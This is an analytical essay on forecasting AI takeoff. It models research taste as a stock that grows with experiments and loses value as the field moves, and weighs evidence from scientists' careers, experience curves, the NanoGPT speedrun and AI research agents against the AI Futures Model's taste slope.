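Forecasts already use β to account for diminishing returns, which reflect a shortage of good ideas. Depreciation is a separate effect, a declining ability to recognise those ideas. The two are hard to tell apart in historical data because both reduce the improvement that researchers get from an average experiment. If human taste has kept up with the field, past estimates of β measure only how much harder ideas have become to find. If taste has fallen behind, those estimates already include some depreciation, and a forecast that added depreciation without lowering β would count the same loss twice.

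### The stock as an equation

Sourbut gives his account in words. The following equation is not his, but it expresses the account in a simple form:

dT/dt = sX − kgT

T is taste, with the median human researcher at 1. X is the number of experiments observed per year, and s is sample efficiency, the taste gained from each experiment. The frontier moves at speed g, and k is the share of existing taste lost per unit of movement.

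Suppose that software efficiency doubles twice a year and that taste loses value at a rate of 25% per doubling. An AI system observes 1,000 experiments a year and gains 0.001 units of taste from each. It therefore gains 1 unit a year and loses half of what it has. If it starts at 1, the level of the median researcher, it initially gains taste at a rate of 1 unit a year and loses it at a rate of 0.5, so its taste improves. Once its taste reaches 2, the loss equals the gain, so it stops improving.

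For a given speed of the frontier, this steady state is:

T = sX / (kg)

The table shows how it changes when k stays at 0.25. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Case | Experiments observed per year (X) | Taste gained per experiment (s) | Doublings of software efficiency per year (g) | Steady-state taste (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.001 | 2 | 2 |
| Twice the experiments | 2,000 | 0.001 | 2 | 4 |
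| Twice the sample efficiency | 1,000 | 0.002 | 2 | 4 |
| Frontier moves twice as fast | 1,000 | 0.001 | 4 | 1 |
| Frontier moves ten times as fast | 1,000 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Frontier and sample efficiency both ten times as high | 1,000 | 0.01 | 20 | 2 |

Doubling sample efficiency doubles taste, which doubles research effort. Doubling the number of experiments has the same effect on taste, but if the extra experiments are the company's own, it also doubles throughput, so research effort quadruples.

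In the earlier example based on Lifland's simulation, a median researcher who normally picks the best of ten candidates would have a taste of roughly 0.2 if they picked at random instead. Taste could hardly fall below that, so a fuller version of the equation would need a floor.

Taste also takes time to reach a new steady state. If the number of experiments doubled overnight, taste would rise from 2 to 2.8 after a year and 3.3 after two, and would eventually level off near 4.

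The equation assumes that the ten-thousandth experiment adds as much taste as the first. People and models usually learn less from each new example of something familiar. If taste grows the same way, doubling the number of experiments would produce less than twice as much of it.

Effective compute doesn't appear in the equation, so a larger model has better taste only if it learns more from each experiment or if what it learns stays useful for longer.

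### Whether the historical slope already includes experience

A defender of the AI Futures Model could reply that its taste slope already includes the effect of experience, because newer models had also learned from more experiments.

Researchers who study technology costs face a similar problem. A participant in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues that used data on 62 technologies to compare rules for predicting costs. One rule used total units produced, and another used the passage of time. The production rule was only slightly better, because production usually grows exponentially. In AI, experience and effective compute have also grown together.

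The reply therefore works for the past, but it fails for a takeoff in which software improves rapidly on a fixed supply of chips.

The way the developers estimated the slope has another problem. Many metrics of AI progress through the human range come from fixed tests, such as a virology exam whose questions stay the same as AIs improve. Scores on these tests include what AIs gained from experience, but not what they would have lost if the subject had changed. Using them is like measuring the growth of taste with g set to zero in the equation.

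AIs have also become more useful in real research, where the problems do change, but this doesn't give the developers a slope. To measure depreciation, they would need to test an old model's judgement on successive generations of problems and see how quickly it got worse.

### A reader's question about throughput

In the last comment in the same discussion, a reader points out that AI coding tools let researchers run many more experiments and see the results sooner, which should help them develop taste faster. The reader asks whether the AI Futures Model captures this or makes taste depend only on effective compute. Nobody had answered by June 2026.

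The model's formulas supply the answer. Extra experiments improve AI taste only through better software, and they don't improve human taste at all.

The omission probably makes the model a little too pessimistic about the years before AIs replace human researchers. In the example above, doubling the number of experiments would improve taste by 40% in a year. Faster coding might not double that number, though, because researchers would run short of chips first. Researchers who leave experiments to AI agents may also look less closely at each result and so learn less from it.

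### Textbooks, logs and interviews

An AI system can learn some research taste from its training data, which include textbooks, papers and online arguments about why experiments failed. An AI company can add its own research logs and interviews with its best researchers about how they choose which experiments to run.

Sourbut expects such material to give a useful but incomplete start. Much of what good researchers know is secret, and much has never been put into words. People tend to learn more by doing research than by reading about it, probably because a written account leaves out most of what the researcher saw. An AI trained on logs and interviews would also be competing with the combined experience of everyone at the company, most of it unwritten.

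Even excellent records raise taste only once. In the equation, they add to T but don't change s, X, k or g, so the steady state stays the same. If interviews raise an AI's taste from 2 to 4 in the first example, where the steady state is 2, it falls to 3.2 after one year, 2.7 after two and 2.2 after five.

Those dates assume that software efficiency keeps doubling twice a year. Since the loss depends on how far the frontier moves, the boost from the interviews halves every 2.8 doublings. That takes about 17 months at two doublings a year, but less than three weeks at one doubling a week.

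A company could repeat the interviews every month, which would provide a flow of new experience as the experts passed on what they had just learned from their own experiments. But this works only while people are still close to the frontier. Once AIs run all the research, the experts have little new to report.

Ruthenis reaches a related conclusion in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* about conceptually new work, which Ruthenis thinks language models are very bad at. If so, the models might still improve as companies hired scientists and trained models on the scientists' taste, but the supply of such data would determine how fast they improved.

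A one-time boost could still matter a great deal. Sourbut says it isn't clear how limited the boost would be, and that it might carry an AI some way past the current frontier. If the boost halves with every 2.8 doublings of software efficiency, and an AI needs only two or three doublings to reach an important milestone, more than half of the boost would remain for most of that progress, but it would help little if the AI needed twenty.

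### Learning from more experiments

In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman's critique of the AI 2027 forecast, Sourbut says he thinks an AI would need at least one of three advantages to choose experiments better than people do: far more observations, superhuman sample efficiency, or extremely long reasoning on top of weak taste. In the equation, more observations raise X and better sample efficiency raises s. Longer reasoning changes neither, but makes better use of the taste an AI already has.

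AI systems could observe more experiments than human experts because copies can share what they find. The participant who thought experience of AI research was enough gave the example of a frontier that takes 1,000 experiments to advance by one step. A human expert might see ten of them, while an AI that learns from all its copies would see all 1,000.

The steady state depends on this number, since X/g is the number of experiments observed per step of the frontier. With the same sample efficiency and rate of depreciation, the AI would have 100 times the expert's taste. It could also match the expert while learning only a hundredth as much from each experiment, so the poor sample efficiency of current AI doesn't by itself show that AI will have worse taste than the expert.

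Sourbut accepted the point but thought the gap was smaller, because people also learn from their colleagues, with some loss. If an expert learns a tenth as much from a colleague's experiment as from one of their own, the ten direct observations and 990 indirect ones are worth 109 experiments, and the AI's advantage falls from 100-fold to about ninefold. If the expert learns half as much from colleagues, the advantage is about twofold. Sourbut suspects that people in the same company learn a lot from one another.

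Sharing also has a limit. Once every copy learns from every result, the copies can observe more only by running more experiments, which takes chips. Better taste may even leave less to learn from, because a company that chooses experiments well needs fewer of them to advance by a step. The reply gives a reason to expect that AI taste could exceed human taste, but it doesn't show that taste would keep rising.

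It is unclear how much one copy can learn from another's work. According to *Reinforcement learning, agency, and taste*, training shapes only the behaviour an agent itself used to earn its reward. The piece cites an experiment in which Held and Hein raised kittens in pairs. One kitten in each pair walked around a chamber while the other saw the same sights from a gondola. Only the kittens that walked developed normal coordination. The others didn't stretch out their paws when lowered towards a surface, and they didn't avoid visible drops.

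This argument is stronger against learning from human records than against learning from copies. Copies of one model start with the same weights, so they would probably have made much the same choices. A company can also train all of them on any copy's choices and rewards. A human log contains choices that the model might never have considered. The kittens were also learning to control their bodies, which requires movement. Judging research seems to require less participation, since models learned to predict citations and journal decisions from outcomes they had no part in.

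In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo considers poor data efficiency and the lack of continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job) the two most plausible limits of current AI methods. But he suggests that learning from "the whole fleet of deployed agents" might make up for poor data efficiency, and that regular weight updates, very large stores of files and quickly built training environments might make up for the lack of continual learning.

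The size of the fleet is a misleading guide to how much its taste in AI research will improve. Most deployed agents do things like fixing customers' software, which may improve their general skills but rarely involves an experiment on how to train better models. If the fleet completes ten million tasks a year and one in 100,000 is a frontier experiment, that adds 100 experiments to the 1,000 that the company runs itself. Kokotajlo's reply is more convincing for the company's own research agents, but for them it amounts to sharing among copies, which chips limit in the same way.

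His point about regular updates does answer the objection that an AI must learn continually, as a person does, to keep its taste current. The company could collect a month of results from every copy and train the next version on them. Taste would then improve in steps, and each version's taste would be slightly out of date by the time its replacement arrived. That lag matters mainly in a very fast takeoff.

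By the end of the exchange about copies, Sourbut thought he and the other participant had basically the same model with different numbers. The other participant expected AIs to gather more frontier experience in under a year than a human expert has. Sourbut was unsure whether a year would be enough to exceed the best human taste in most fields. He thought it might be enough in software, where AIs can run most experiments on computers.

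### Learning more from each experiment

Human teams can raise their sample efficiency only by recruiting very sharp people and organising them well. Sourbut thinks it would be very difficult to double a top team's taste this way. The basic methods for training AI systems need far more examples than people do, so turning an AI into a good researcher might take more resources than training a human. He adds that larger models may be closing this gap, and so may methods that let a model learn from a few examples, such as putting them in the text it reads.

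This suggests the most promising defence of the compute-based rule, which is that more capable models learn more from each experiment, so sample efficiency, s, rises with effective compute and raises taste. In Lifland's December 2025 figures, a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies taste by 1.77. If the same increase also multiplied s by 1.77, with everything else fixed, the steady state would be multiplied by 1.77 and the two rules would agree.

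They stop agreeing when the frontier speeds up. If it moved ten times as fast with no more experiments, sample efficiency would have to rise almost 18-fold to produce the same improvement in taste. A more capable AI might make up part of the difference by learning lessons that stay valid for longer, since halving k has the same effect on the steady state as doubling s. The defence can therefore succeed only if capability improves learning or generalisation fast enough to keep up with the frontier, and the AI Futures Model includes no check that it does.

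Sourbut doubts that research will improve sample efficiency as readily as it improves effective compute, partly because gains in effective compute are easier to verify. A company can check fairly quickly whether a new method reaches the same test score with half the chips. To check whether an AI develops taste from half as many experiments, the company has to let the AI do research for a while and then judge its choices.

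The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a more basic doubt in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calling it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic learning abilities would work out how to learn efficiently, a problem people have failed to solve for most of a century. Patel has since become much more confident about the pace of progress.

The earlier argument was weak in any case, because a researcher doesn't need to have an ability to build a system that has it. People have written chess programs that play far better than they do. An AI that learned inefficiently could still discover a better learning method if it could test many candidates. Kokotajlo thinks scaled-up versions of current systems might automate most AI research, and that breakthroughs in learning would follow soon after. That is plausible, but it assumes these systems would already have enough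 taste to find the breakthroughs.

Taste might also raise its own sample efficiency. *You can't skip exploration* describes a loop in which good judgement leads to more informative experiments, and these in turn improve judgement. The equation above leaves this out by holding s constant. If s is proportional to taste instead, it becomes:

dT/dt = (cX − kg) × T

Here c is a constant. Taste now grows exponentially if cX is greater than kg and shrinks if cX is smaller, instead of settling at a steady level. With c at 0.0005 and the other numbers from the first example, gains and losses cancel out at any level of taste. From there, 10% more experiments would make taste grow by 5% a year, while a frontier moving 10% faster would make it shrink by 5% a year.

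So an experience-based rule doesn't have to produce a plateau. The truth probably lies between the two versions. Well-chosen experiments surely teach more than careless ones, but ten times the taste may not make every result ten times as instructive.

### Thinking longer before each experiment

If an AI thinks much faster than people, it could spend the equivalent of months planning each experiment. It could produce thousands of proposals and run only the best. Sourbut tentatively believes that the returns to this extra thinking fall off sharply until the AI gets new results.

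He argues that generating many independent proposals and picking the best has worse than logarithmic returns for most sensible distributions of quality, so each tenfold increase in thinking adds less than the last. This holds if the value of proposals follows a normal distribution, but not for the lognormal distribution in Lifland's simulation. There, each tenfold increase in proposals adds more value than the one before, although it multiplies the value by a smaller factor.

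Poor judgement is a more serious limit. Suppose that an AI can tell the better of two random proposals 60% of the time, while a good human researcher can do so 77% of the time. If the value of proposals is lognormally distributed with a log standard deviation of 1, the human's pick from ten proposals is typically worth 3.2 times a random one. To make up for its weaker taste, the AI has to choose from 10,000 proposals, a thousand times as many, and its pick is then typically worth 3.3 times a random one. It needs so many because a longer list also contains more bad ideas that look good to it.

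Sourbut acknowledges that real planning can do better than this. Researchers combine proposals and fix their weaknesses instead of starting over each time. But an AI also needs taste to tell whether a revision is an improvement. If it wrongly believes that a technique fails in large models, it may carry the mistake through every revision.

A good simulation could reveal such mistakes without a full experiment. Sourbut notes that researchers could run their experiments inside a perfect simulation, and that even an imperfect one could help them predict results. In AI research, the nearest equivalent is often a small training run. It uses less computing power than a large one, but still uses some, and its results may not hold at the scale that matters.

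## What data could set the rate of learning from experience

To use the experience-based rule, forecasters would need to know how much taste a system gains from each experiment and how much of that taste goes out of date as the field changes. They have no direct measurement of either for AI research. The closest data come from scientists' careers, industries whose costs fell as they produced more, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and AI agents that do research. Most of these data show only a net result, since people and systems may get better at choosing what to try even as the good options run out.

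### Scientists' careers

If taste keeps improving with experience, scientists' later papers should on average be better than their early ones. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues looked for this trend in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), which studied 2,887 physicists who had each published for at least 20 years. Measured by citations ten years after publication, a physicist's highest-impact paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers.

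Their model splits impact into two factors:

citations of a paper = Q × p

Q is a property of the scientist, while p varies by project and is treated in the model as luck, with the same distribution for everyone. Q depends on the average logarithm of a scientist's citations, so a single hit barely changes it. According to Quartz's *A new equation suggests scientists are about as good at the start*, the researchers had expected Q to rise with experience but found that it stayed constant. They compared Q in the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each. In 95.1% of cases, Q changed no more than it did when they shuffled the order of the papers.

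This test could easily miss growth in one person. The logarithm of p has a standard deviation of 0.96, so luck alone can make two sets of 25 papers differ by a factor of up to 1.7. Growth shared by everyone would be harder to miss. Suppose that the range from shuffling covers 95% of chance results, and that every physicist wrote 50 papers and improved by 50% between the first 25 and the last 25. Only about 68% of the physicists would then fall within the range, rather than 95%.

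The result counts against the idea that taste keeps growing throughout a career. It is also hard to reconcile with the simplest equation that treats taste as a stock, in which a researcher who sees three times as many experiments eventually has three times the taste. The yearly output of the most successful physicists nearly tripled over their careers, yet Q didn't rise. This may be because senior scientists publish more by leading larger groups, where students see most of the experiments.

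Experience could still matter even if Q is constant. A physicist at the steady state of the stock equation would have a constant Q, but would fall behind after a few years without experiments. Taste may also grow before the data begin. If a student starts with no taste, and taste decays at a rate of half per year as in the earlier example, steady experience brings the student to 95% of the final level in six years. That is about the length of a doctorate, and most of the first 25 papers of a 50-paper career come after it.

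It is also unclear how much of Q is taste. Sinatra and colleagues don't know how much Q depends on a scientist's education or institution, and their equation would be the same if it did. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) gives this as one reason not to interpret Q as ability. A well-known physicist might keep attracting citations after they stop keeping up with the field. The model also counts a project's potential as luck, though choosing promising projects is a large part of taste. Someone who consistently chose better projects would get a higher Q, but the data can't separate good choices from good execution.

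Later work extends the Q model without settling this. In *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra found that the model also fits careers in film, music and books. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) points out that the model mainly describes differences between people, and adds periods in which one person's best works come close together. According to the summary of this research in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, these streaks start at random points in a career, which doesn't look like steadily growing skill. But people tend to explore before a streak, so some kinds of experience may improve a person's work for a while.

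The career data are more useful for estimating how much researchers differ, which the AI Futures Model takes from a handful of opinions. The logarithm of Q has a standard deviation of 0.46 among the physicists, so a physicist one standard deviation above the median gets 1.58 times as many citations per paper as the median, and the best of a thousand gets about 4.1 times as many. The model's original figures for taste were 1.53 and 3.7. The match is encouraging, but citations per physics paper are a loose substitute for the value of an AI experiment, and reputation may account for some of the spread.

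Data on scientists who change fields might show how quickly taste loses value. Their work tends to do worse after the move, and researchers usually attribute this "pivot penalty" to lost expertise, contacts and reputation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) also found a penalty among applicants to doctoral programmes, who did not yet have much expertise to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of that penalty. Part of the pivot penalty therefore seems to come from how a field judges outsiders, and forecasters who treated all of it as lost taste would overestimate the rate of loss.

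### Experience curves in industry

An experience curve relates the cost of a product to the total number of units produced so far, N:

cost = c × N^(−b)

The exponent b sets the rate of learning. If b is 0.4, each doubling of N, the number of units produced, cuts the cost by 24%. Forecasters could model taste with a similar curve, using experiments in place of units and a positive exponent so that taste rises with experiments.

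The exponent b is hard to measure. Suppose that total production grows by 30% a year and cost falls by 10% a year. An exponent of 0.4 fits these figures, but so does an exponent of zero if something unrelated to production lowers the cost by 10% every year. As long as production grows exponentially, both explanations predict the same straight line on a logarithmic chart. This is why production and time predicted costs almost equally well in Nagy and colleagues' study.

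A sudden change in production would show whether time or experience better explains progress, unless falling costs, or the lack of them, caused the change. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Model, a participant found that calendar time explained progress in semiconductors up to 2010 slightly better than cumulative investment did. The participant expected investment to fit better after 2010, but only because companies invested less once progress slowed.

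Uncertainty about b makes a large difference to forecasts of AI taste. In the earlier example of a takeoff month, effective compute grows 36-fold but the number of experiments observed rises by only 10%. Taste would increase by 8% that month if experience explained all the past growth in taste assumed in the example (b = 0.8), and by 140% if experience explained none of it (b = 0).

Even a well-measured exponent would leave out the loss of old experience, because industrial curves measure experience by a factory's total output to date, which never falls. The curves also track the cost of making a product. Sourbut suggests that the closest equivalent in AI is the cost of serving each unit of text to users, which has little to do with judging experiments.

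### Records in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is much closer to AI research. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed score as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips, and each new record comes with its code. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

In February 2025, Tamay Besiroglu noted that the training time fell as a power of the number of records. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* had found a similar pattern in 25 categories of video-game speedruns. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Model later updated the analysis to 58 records and found that each doubling of the number of records cut the training time by about 43% until around the twelfth record, and by about 31% after that.

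These figures don't show how much researchers learn from each attempt, because a record is a successful attempt and nobody submits the failures. One contributor spent about three days trying some 30 ideas, and one became a record. If that contributor's taste improved until one idea in ten worked, the next record would take a third as many attempts, but the chart of training time against the number of records would not change.

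The early part could also be steep because contributors had more known techniques left to borrow. METR found that they mostly borrowed or adapted known techniques for the first 20 records and invented more of their own later. In a second study, METR (2026) estimated that an original change took about eight times as much work per 1% of improvement as a borrowed one. Progress per record could therefore have slowed even if the contributors' taste was improving.

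Calendar time is no better a measure of experience. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months.

The second METR study comes closer to what forecasters need because it estimates the hours of work behind each record. A language model estimated how long each change had taken based on the code, and METR scaled these estimates up by 58% to match what contributors remembered. The 82 records took about 1,650 hours in total. From the nineteenth record on, each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, with no clear trend as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

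Two of the most prolific contributors, who had set 25 of the records, gave METR a plausible reason for the lack of a trend. They said their intuition and tools had improved with experience, but the remaining ideas had become harder to find. Neither felt that finding an improvement took less time than before.

The AI Futures Model's formula shows why the data can't separate improving taste from rising difficulty. For a given amount of work, software's growth rate is proportional to T/S^β, where T is research taste and S is the level of the software. If each 1% improvement kept taking the same amount of work, that shows only that taste kept pace with difficulty. METR takes the result to mean that β was about zero over this range, which assumes that contributors didn't get better at finding improvements. With Lifland's β of 0.315, ideas became 24% harder to find as the software doubled in speed,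 so contributors must have become 24% more productive per hour. That 24% would be a usable estimate of learning if β were known from other data, though better tools would account for some of it.

The contributors' estimates for six records are weak evidence of some learning. The first three records took 20 hours per 1% improvement (46 hours for a combined 2.3%), while the last three took 13 (96 hours for 7.5%). But METR chose the six to represent different kinds of change, and another six might show the opposite.

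### Agents with a record of their experiments

AI agents can log every failed attempt, which human contestants rarely do. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. The best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. A learning curve would need to show whether later runs were better chosen than earlier ones, which the best score so far doesn't show.

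Longer runs have the same problem. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, an agent running on Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps after a day and 2,726 after 8.7 days. The published percentages imply a starting point of 3,290, so the agent saved 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days. Its taste may have improved throughout even though its progress slowed, because later savings are harder to find.

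In METR's tests, a longer history didn't obviously lead to better choices. An agent running on GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them new combinations of a few settings, and produced a program about 1% faster. METR thinks its setup used experiments inefficiently, so a better setup might have encouraged the agent to explore more widely.

A fairer test gives the same agent a new problem with and without its earlier records. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* did this with five agents, and one kept a substantial advantage from its records after controls. But comparing some history with none doesn't show how much more an agent would gain from a longer history. The test also measures solution quality rather than compute saved, so forecasters can't convert the benefit into value per experiment. The agent studies therefore don't yet provide an effect size that forecasters could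 use as a learning rate.

The nearest figure for the rate of loss comes from Gong and colleagues' test of journal decisions. Training on the older decisions improved on random guessing by about a third less than training on recent ones did, though the smaller number of older records may explain some of the gap. Management research also changes at its own pace, so a loss over several years in that field can't be converted into a loss per doubling of AI software efficiency.

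### An experiment that would measure both rates

Researchers could measure this rate directly by giving copies of one AI model different amounts of the model's own experimental history. Each copy would then work on problems that are progressively less related to that history. The score would be the compute each copy needs to reach a fixed result, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests.

Suppose that taste relative to a copy with no history follows a simple formula:

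relative taste = 1 + s × N × e^(−k × d)

N is the number of experiments in the history, and d is the distance to the new problem, in doublings of software efficiency. With the invented values from the stock equation, an s of 0.001 and a k of 0.25, the experiment would give these results:

| Experiments in the history | No distance | 2 doublings away | 4 doublings away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
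| 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 4,000 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

The change down each column shows the rate of learning, and the change across each row shows the rate of loss. If gains from experience diminish, the numbers in each column will rise more slowly than the ones shown here. Under a strict compute-based rule, every number would be 1, because all the copies have the same effective compute.

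Including a copy with no history makes it possible to separate the value of experience from the difficulty of finding ideas, which the data on careers and the speedrun do not allow. If ideas are harder to find on the more distant problems, they are harder for every copy to find, so the difficulty cancels out of the ratio and the ratio measures only the value of the history.

Other advantages could be mistaken for taste. A copy with a history might reuse old code, so every copy should start from the same program. A copy with a history might also benefit just from seeing how researchers lay out an experiment. To check for this, some copies could receive the same records with the results shuffled among the experiments. If they did as well as the copies with correct records, the benefit wouldn't come from knowing what worked.

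The problems would also have to be private. When METR started agents from a November 2024 speedrun record, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and used ideas from later records. A company could avoid this by using successive versions of its own unpublished training code, which would also give a natural scale for distance. The speedrun's 31-fold improvement is about five doublings, so a few years of a company's code should cover a useful range.

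That range matters because small losses are hard to detect. In the example, a history of 1,000 experiments makes taste 2.0 with no distance and 1.8 at one doubling of distance. If the logarithm of taste varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, researchers would need about 290 runs at each distance to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At four doublings, where taste is 1.4, they would need about 27. METR spent up to $10,000 on each of its runs. At that price, the comparison would cost about $5.7 million at one doubling and $540,000 at four, excluding the copies with no history.

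The measured rate of learning could depend on how the model stores its history. A copy that consults notes may learn less than one retrained on the same experiments. A company automating its research could use both methods, so the experiment should test both.

The study should also include a second model with about ten times the effective compute. Comparing the two models without history would show how much taste comes from general capability alone. Comparing their gains from the same history would show whether the more capable model learns more from each experiment, and comparing how much of those gains they lose would show whether its lessons last longer. The best defence of the compute-based rule depends on those two differences.

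## How much projected acceleration depends on the assumption

Until someone runs such an experiment, forecasters have to assume a rule for how taste changes, and the formulas show how much the choice matters. In the simplest case, a company has automated all its research and has a fixed supply of chips. Its experiment throughput stays constant, so any acceleration has to come from better taste.

### When better taste is enough

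Under the compute-based rule, taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute. With training compute fixed, effective compute grows only as fast as software efficiency, S. The pace of progress, meaning the growth rate of software efficiency, is then:

g ∝ T × X / S^β ∝ S^(m − β)

The condition for a taste-only singularity is that m is greater than β. Each software improvement then raises taste by more than it raises the difficulty of the next one, so progress keeps speeding up. If m is smaller than β, progress slows even though taste keeps improving.

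In the AI Futures Model, the number b measures the strength of this effect by comparing how long successive doublings of research speed take. Research speed is how many times faster the company works than it would with human researchers alone. With throughput fixed, research speed doubles whenever taste does.

For taste to double, software efficiency has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/m). By then, further improvements are 2^(β/m) times as hard to find, while the company's taste is only twice as good. The next doubling of taste requires the same proportional rise in software efficiency, so it takes 2^(β/m)/2 times as long as the last one:

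b = 2^(β/m − 1)

Lifland's medians in December 2025 were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m. With these values, software efficiency has to rise 16-fold to double taste, and that rise makes improvements 2.4 times as hard to find. This puts b at about 1.2, so each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the one before.

When b is below 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into a finite time, equal to the length of the first doubling divided by 1 − b. If b were 0.5, the lowest value this formula allows, that time would be twice the length of the first doubling. The formula gives 0.5 when β is zero and ideas never get harder to find. In reality, taste would reach its ceiling before the end of that time.

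In the April 2025 forecast behind AI 2027, b was about 0.7. Davidson and Houlden's median parameters imply 0.89, because in their model research speed rises with software to the power of 0.3 and difficulty rises with software to the power of 0.25. Lifland's December medians were therefore the least explosive of the three.

### What the simulations add

Lifland was very unsure of his inputs, so the developers ran many simulations with different values. In 38% of them, taste alone made each doubling faster than the last. In 17%, b was below 0.7, making them at least as aggressive as AI 2027. With β at 0.315, a b of 0.7 requires an m of 0.65, more than two and a half times Lifland's median.

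A fast takeoff doesn't require a taste-only singularity. Only 17% of the simulations matched AI 2027's b, but the model's estimated chance of getting from a superhuman coder to ASI as quickly as the AI 2027 median was 38%. The developers think this is mainly because the newer model lets the supply of chips grow. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* had similarly argued that even when taste can't sustain an explosion by itself, its gains add to those from faster thinking, more copies and better coding.

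The effect of more chips is large when m is close to β. Once coding labour is abundant, throughput rises with the 0.65 power of experiment compute. Extra training compute also improves taste. If both kinds of compute, C, grow together, then:

g ∝ C^(m + 0.65) × S^(m − β)

Suppose that b is above 1, compute doubles every year, and software efficiency starts out doubling twice a year. If taste stayed fixed, software efficiency would keep doubling about twice a year. With m at 0.248, it would be doubling seven times a year after three years, and the pace would eventually level off at about thirteen doublings a year.

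In the developers' sensitivity analysis, the time from the Automated Coder to ASI is very sensitive to the taste slope. Several other inputs can also stretch it beyond six and a half years, compared with about five years in the median simulation:

- the top-to-median taste multiplier
- the taste of the first Automated Coder
- how fast software efficiency was growing in 2024
- how much research slows with a tenth of the experiment compute
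- how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour
- how far AI has to surpass the best researcher before it matches top experts in nearly all other cognitive work

Even assumptions about the years before takeoff affect how long takeoff lasts. One input controls whether each doubling of the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete is easier or harder than the last. When a reader of the December release changed it from 0.90 to 1.00, takeoff lengthened from 2.7 years to over four. One of the developers then delayed the Automated Coder to around the start of 2040 in two ways, and takeoff lasted four years and two months both times. The developer attributed the longer takeoff to compute growing more slowly by then, so that new chips speed up a later takeoff less.

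This is a problem because the start date is very uncertain. METR found that the same input could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo also doubts that later takeoffs would be slower, because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then. The first methods to automate research might use that compute inefficiently, leaving much room for quick gains.

### Forecasters on both sides of the threshold

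In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group that develops the model, published new taste slopes and multipliers for three forecasters, but no new values of b. Since m is proportional to the slope and to the logarithm of the multiplier, the new values follow approximately from the old ones. For Lifland:

m = 0.248 × (2.3 × ln 4) / (2.1 × ln 3.7) = 0.288

The calculation assumes that Lifland's slope was already 2.1 in December 2025. It also uses his December β of 0.315 for everyone, because the August update doesn't give a β for each forecaster. The last column of the table shows how long taste would take to rise from the level of the Superhuman AI Researcher to that of the superintelligent AI researcher if chips are fixed and software efficiency starts out doubling once a month. That starting pace is only illustrative.

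| Forecaster | m | b | Months between the two milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 0.248 | 1.21 | 22 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 0.288 | 1.07 | 16 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 0.357 | 0.92 | 10 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 0.375 | 0.89 | 9 |

Halstead's and Kokotajlo's estimates produce a taste-only singularity and Lifland's don't, but the number of months doesn't drop sharply as b crosses 1, because a slight acceleration looks much like a slight slowdown over a range this short. The months fall steadily down the table, mostly because a steeper slope means software has to improve less to reach the next milestone.

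The disagreement is also small compared with the uncertainty. The two December shares, 38% below 1 and 17% below 0.7, roughly fit a lognormal distribution centred on 1.2. If the August distributions were as wide as this one, the chance of a taste-only singularity would be about 46% for Lifland, 56% for Halstead and 58% for Kokotajlo.

The threshold is easier to compare with data as a yearly growth rate. If effective compute grows 36-fold a year, as Lifland's figures imply, m equals β when AI taste grows 3.1-fold (36^0.315) a year. Of the three August estimates, only Lifland's 2.8 is below this threshold. A benchmark would have to measure the growth of taste quite precisely to show whether it is above or below 3.1.

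### How secure β and m are

Measuring taste better wouldn't settle the question by itself, because β is uncertain too. If β were 9% lower, Lifland's August estimates would also give a taste-only singularity, and if it were 20% higher, nobody's estimates would. The reader who asked whether more experiments improve taste also asked what data β was based on, and why a historical rate of diminishing returns should still apply once AIs assist with research.

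*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains why such estimates are weak. Counts of papers miss ideas that companies borrow from other fields, while counts of one company's staff and chips miss research done elsewhere. For output, the estimates tend to use average growth rates and assume that software has improved at a constant rate.

If the rate was constant, β is the growth of research effort divided by the growth of software efficiency, both in doublings per year. An error in measured software growth then changes both β and m, because faster software growth also means faster growth in effective compute. Suppose software and training compute appeared to contribute equally to growth in effective compute, but software actually grew twice as fast as measured. β would fall by half, to 0.158, and m would fall by a third, to 0.165. Lifland's December b would drop from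 1.21 to 0.97. Correcting β but not m would give a b of 0.78, which implies a much stronger explosion.

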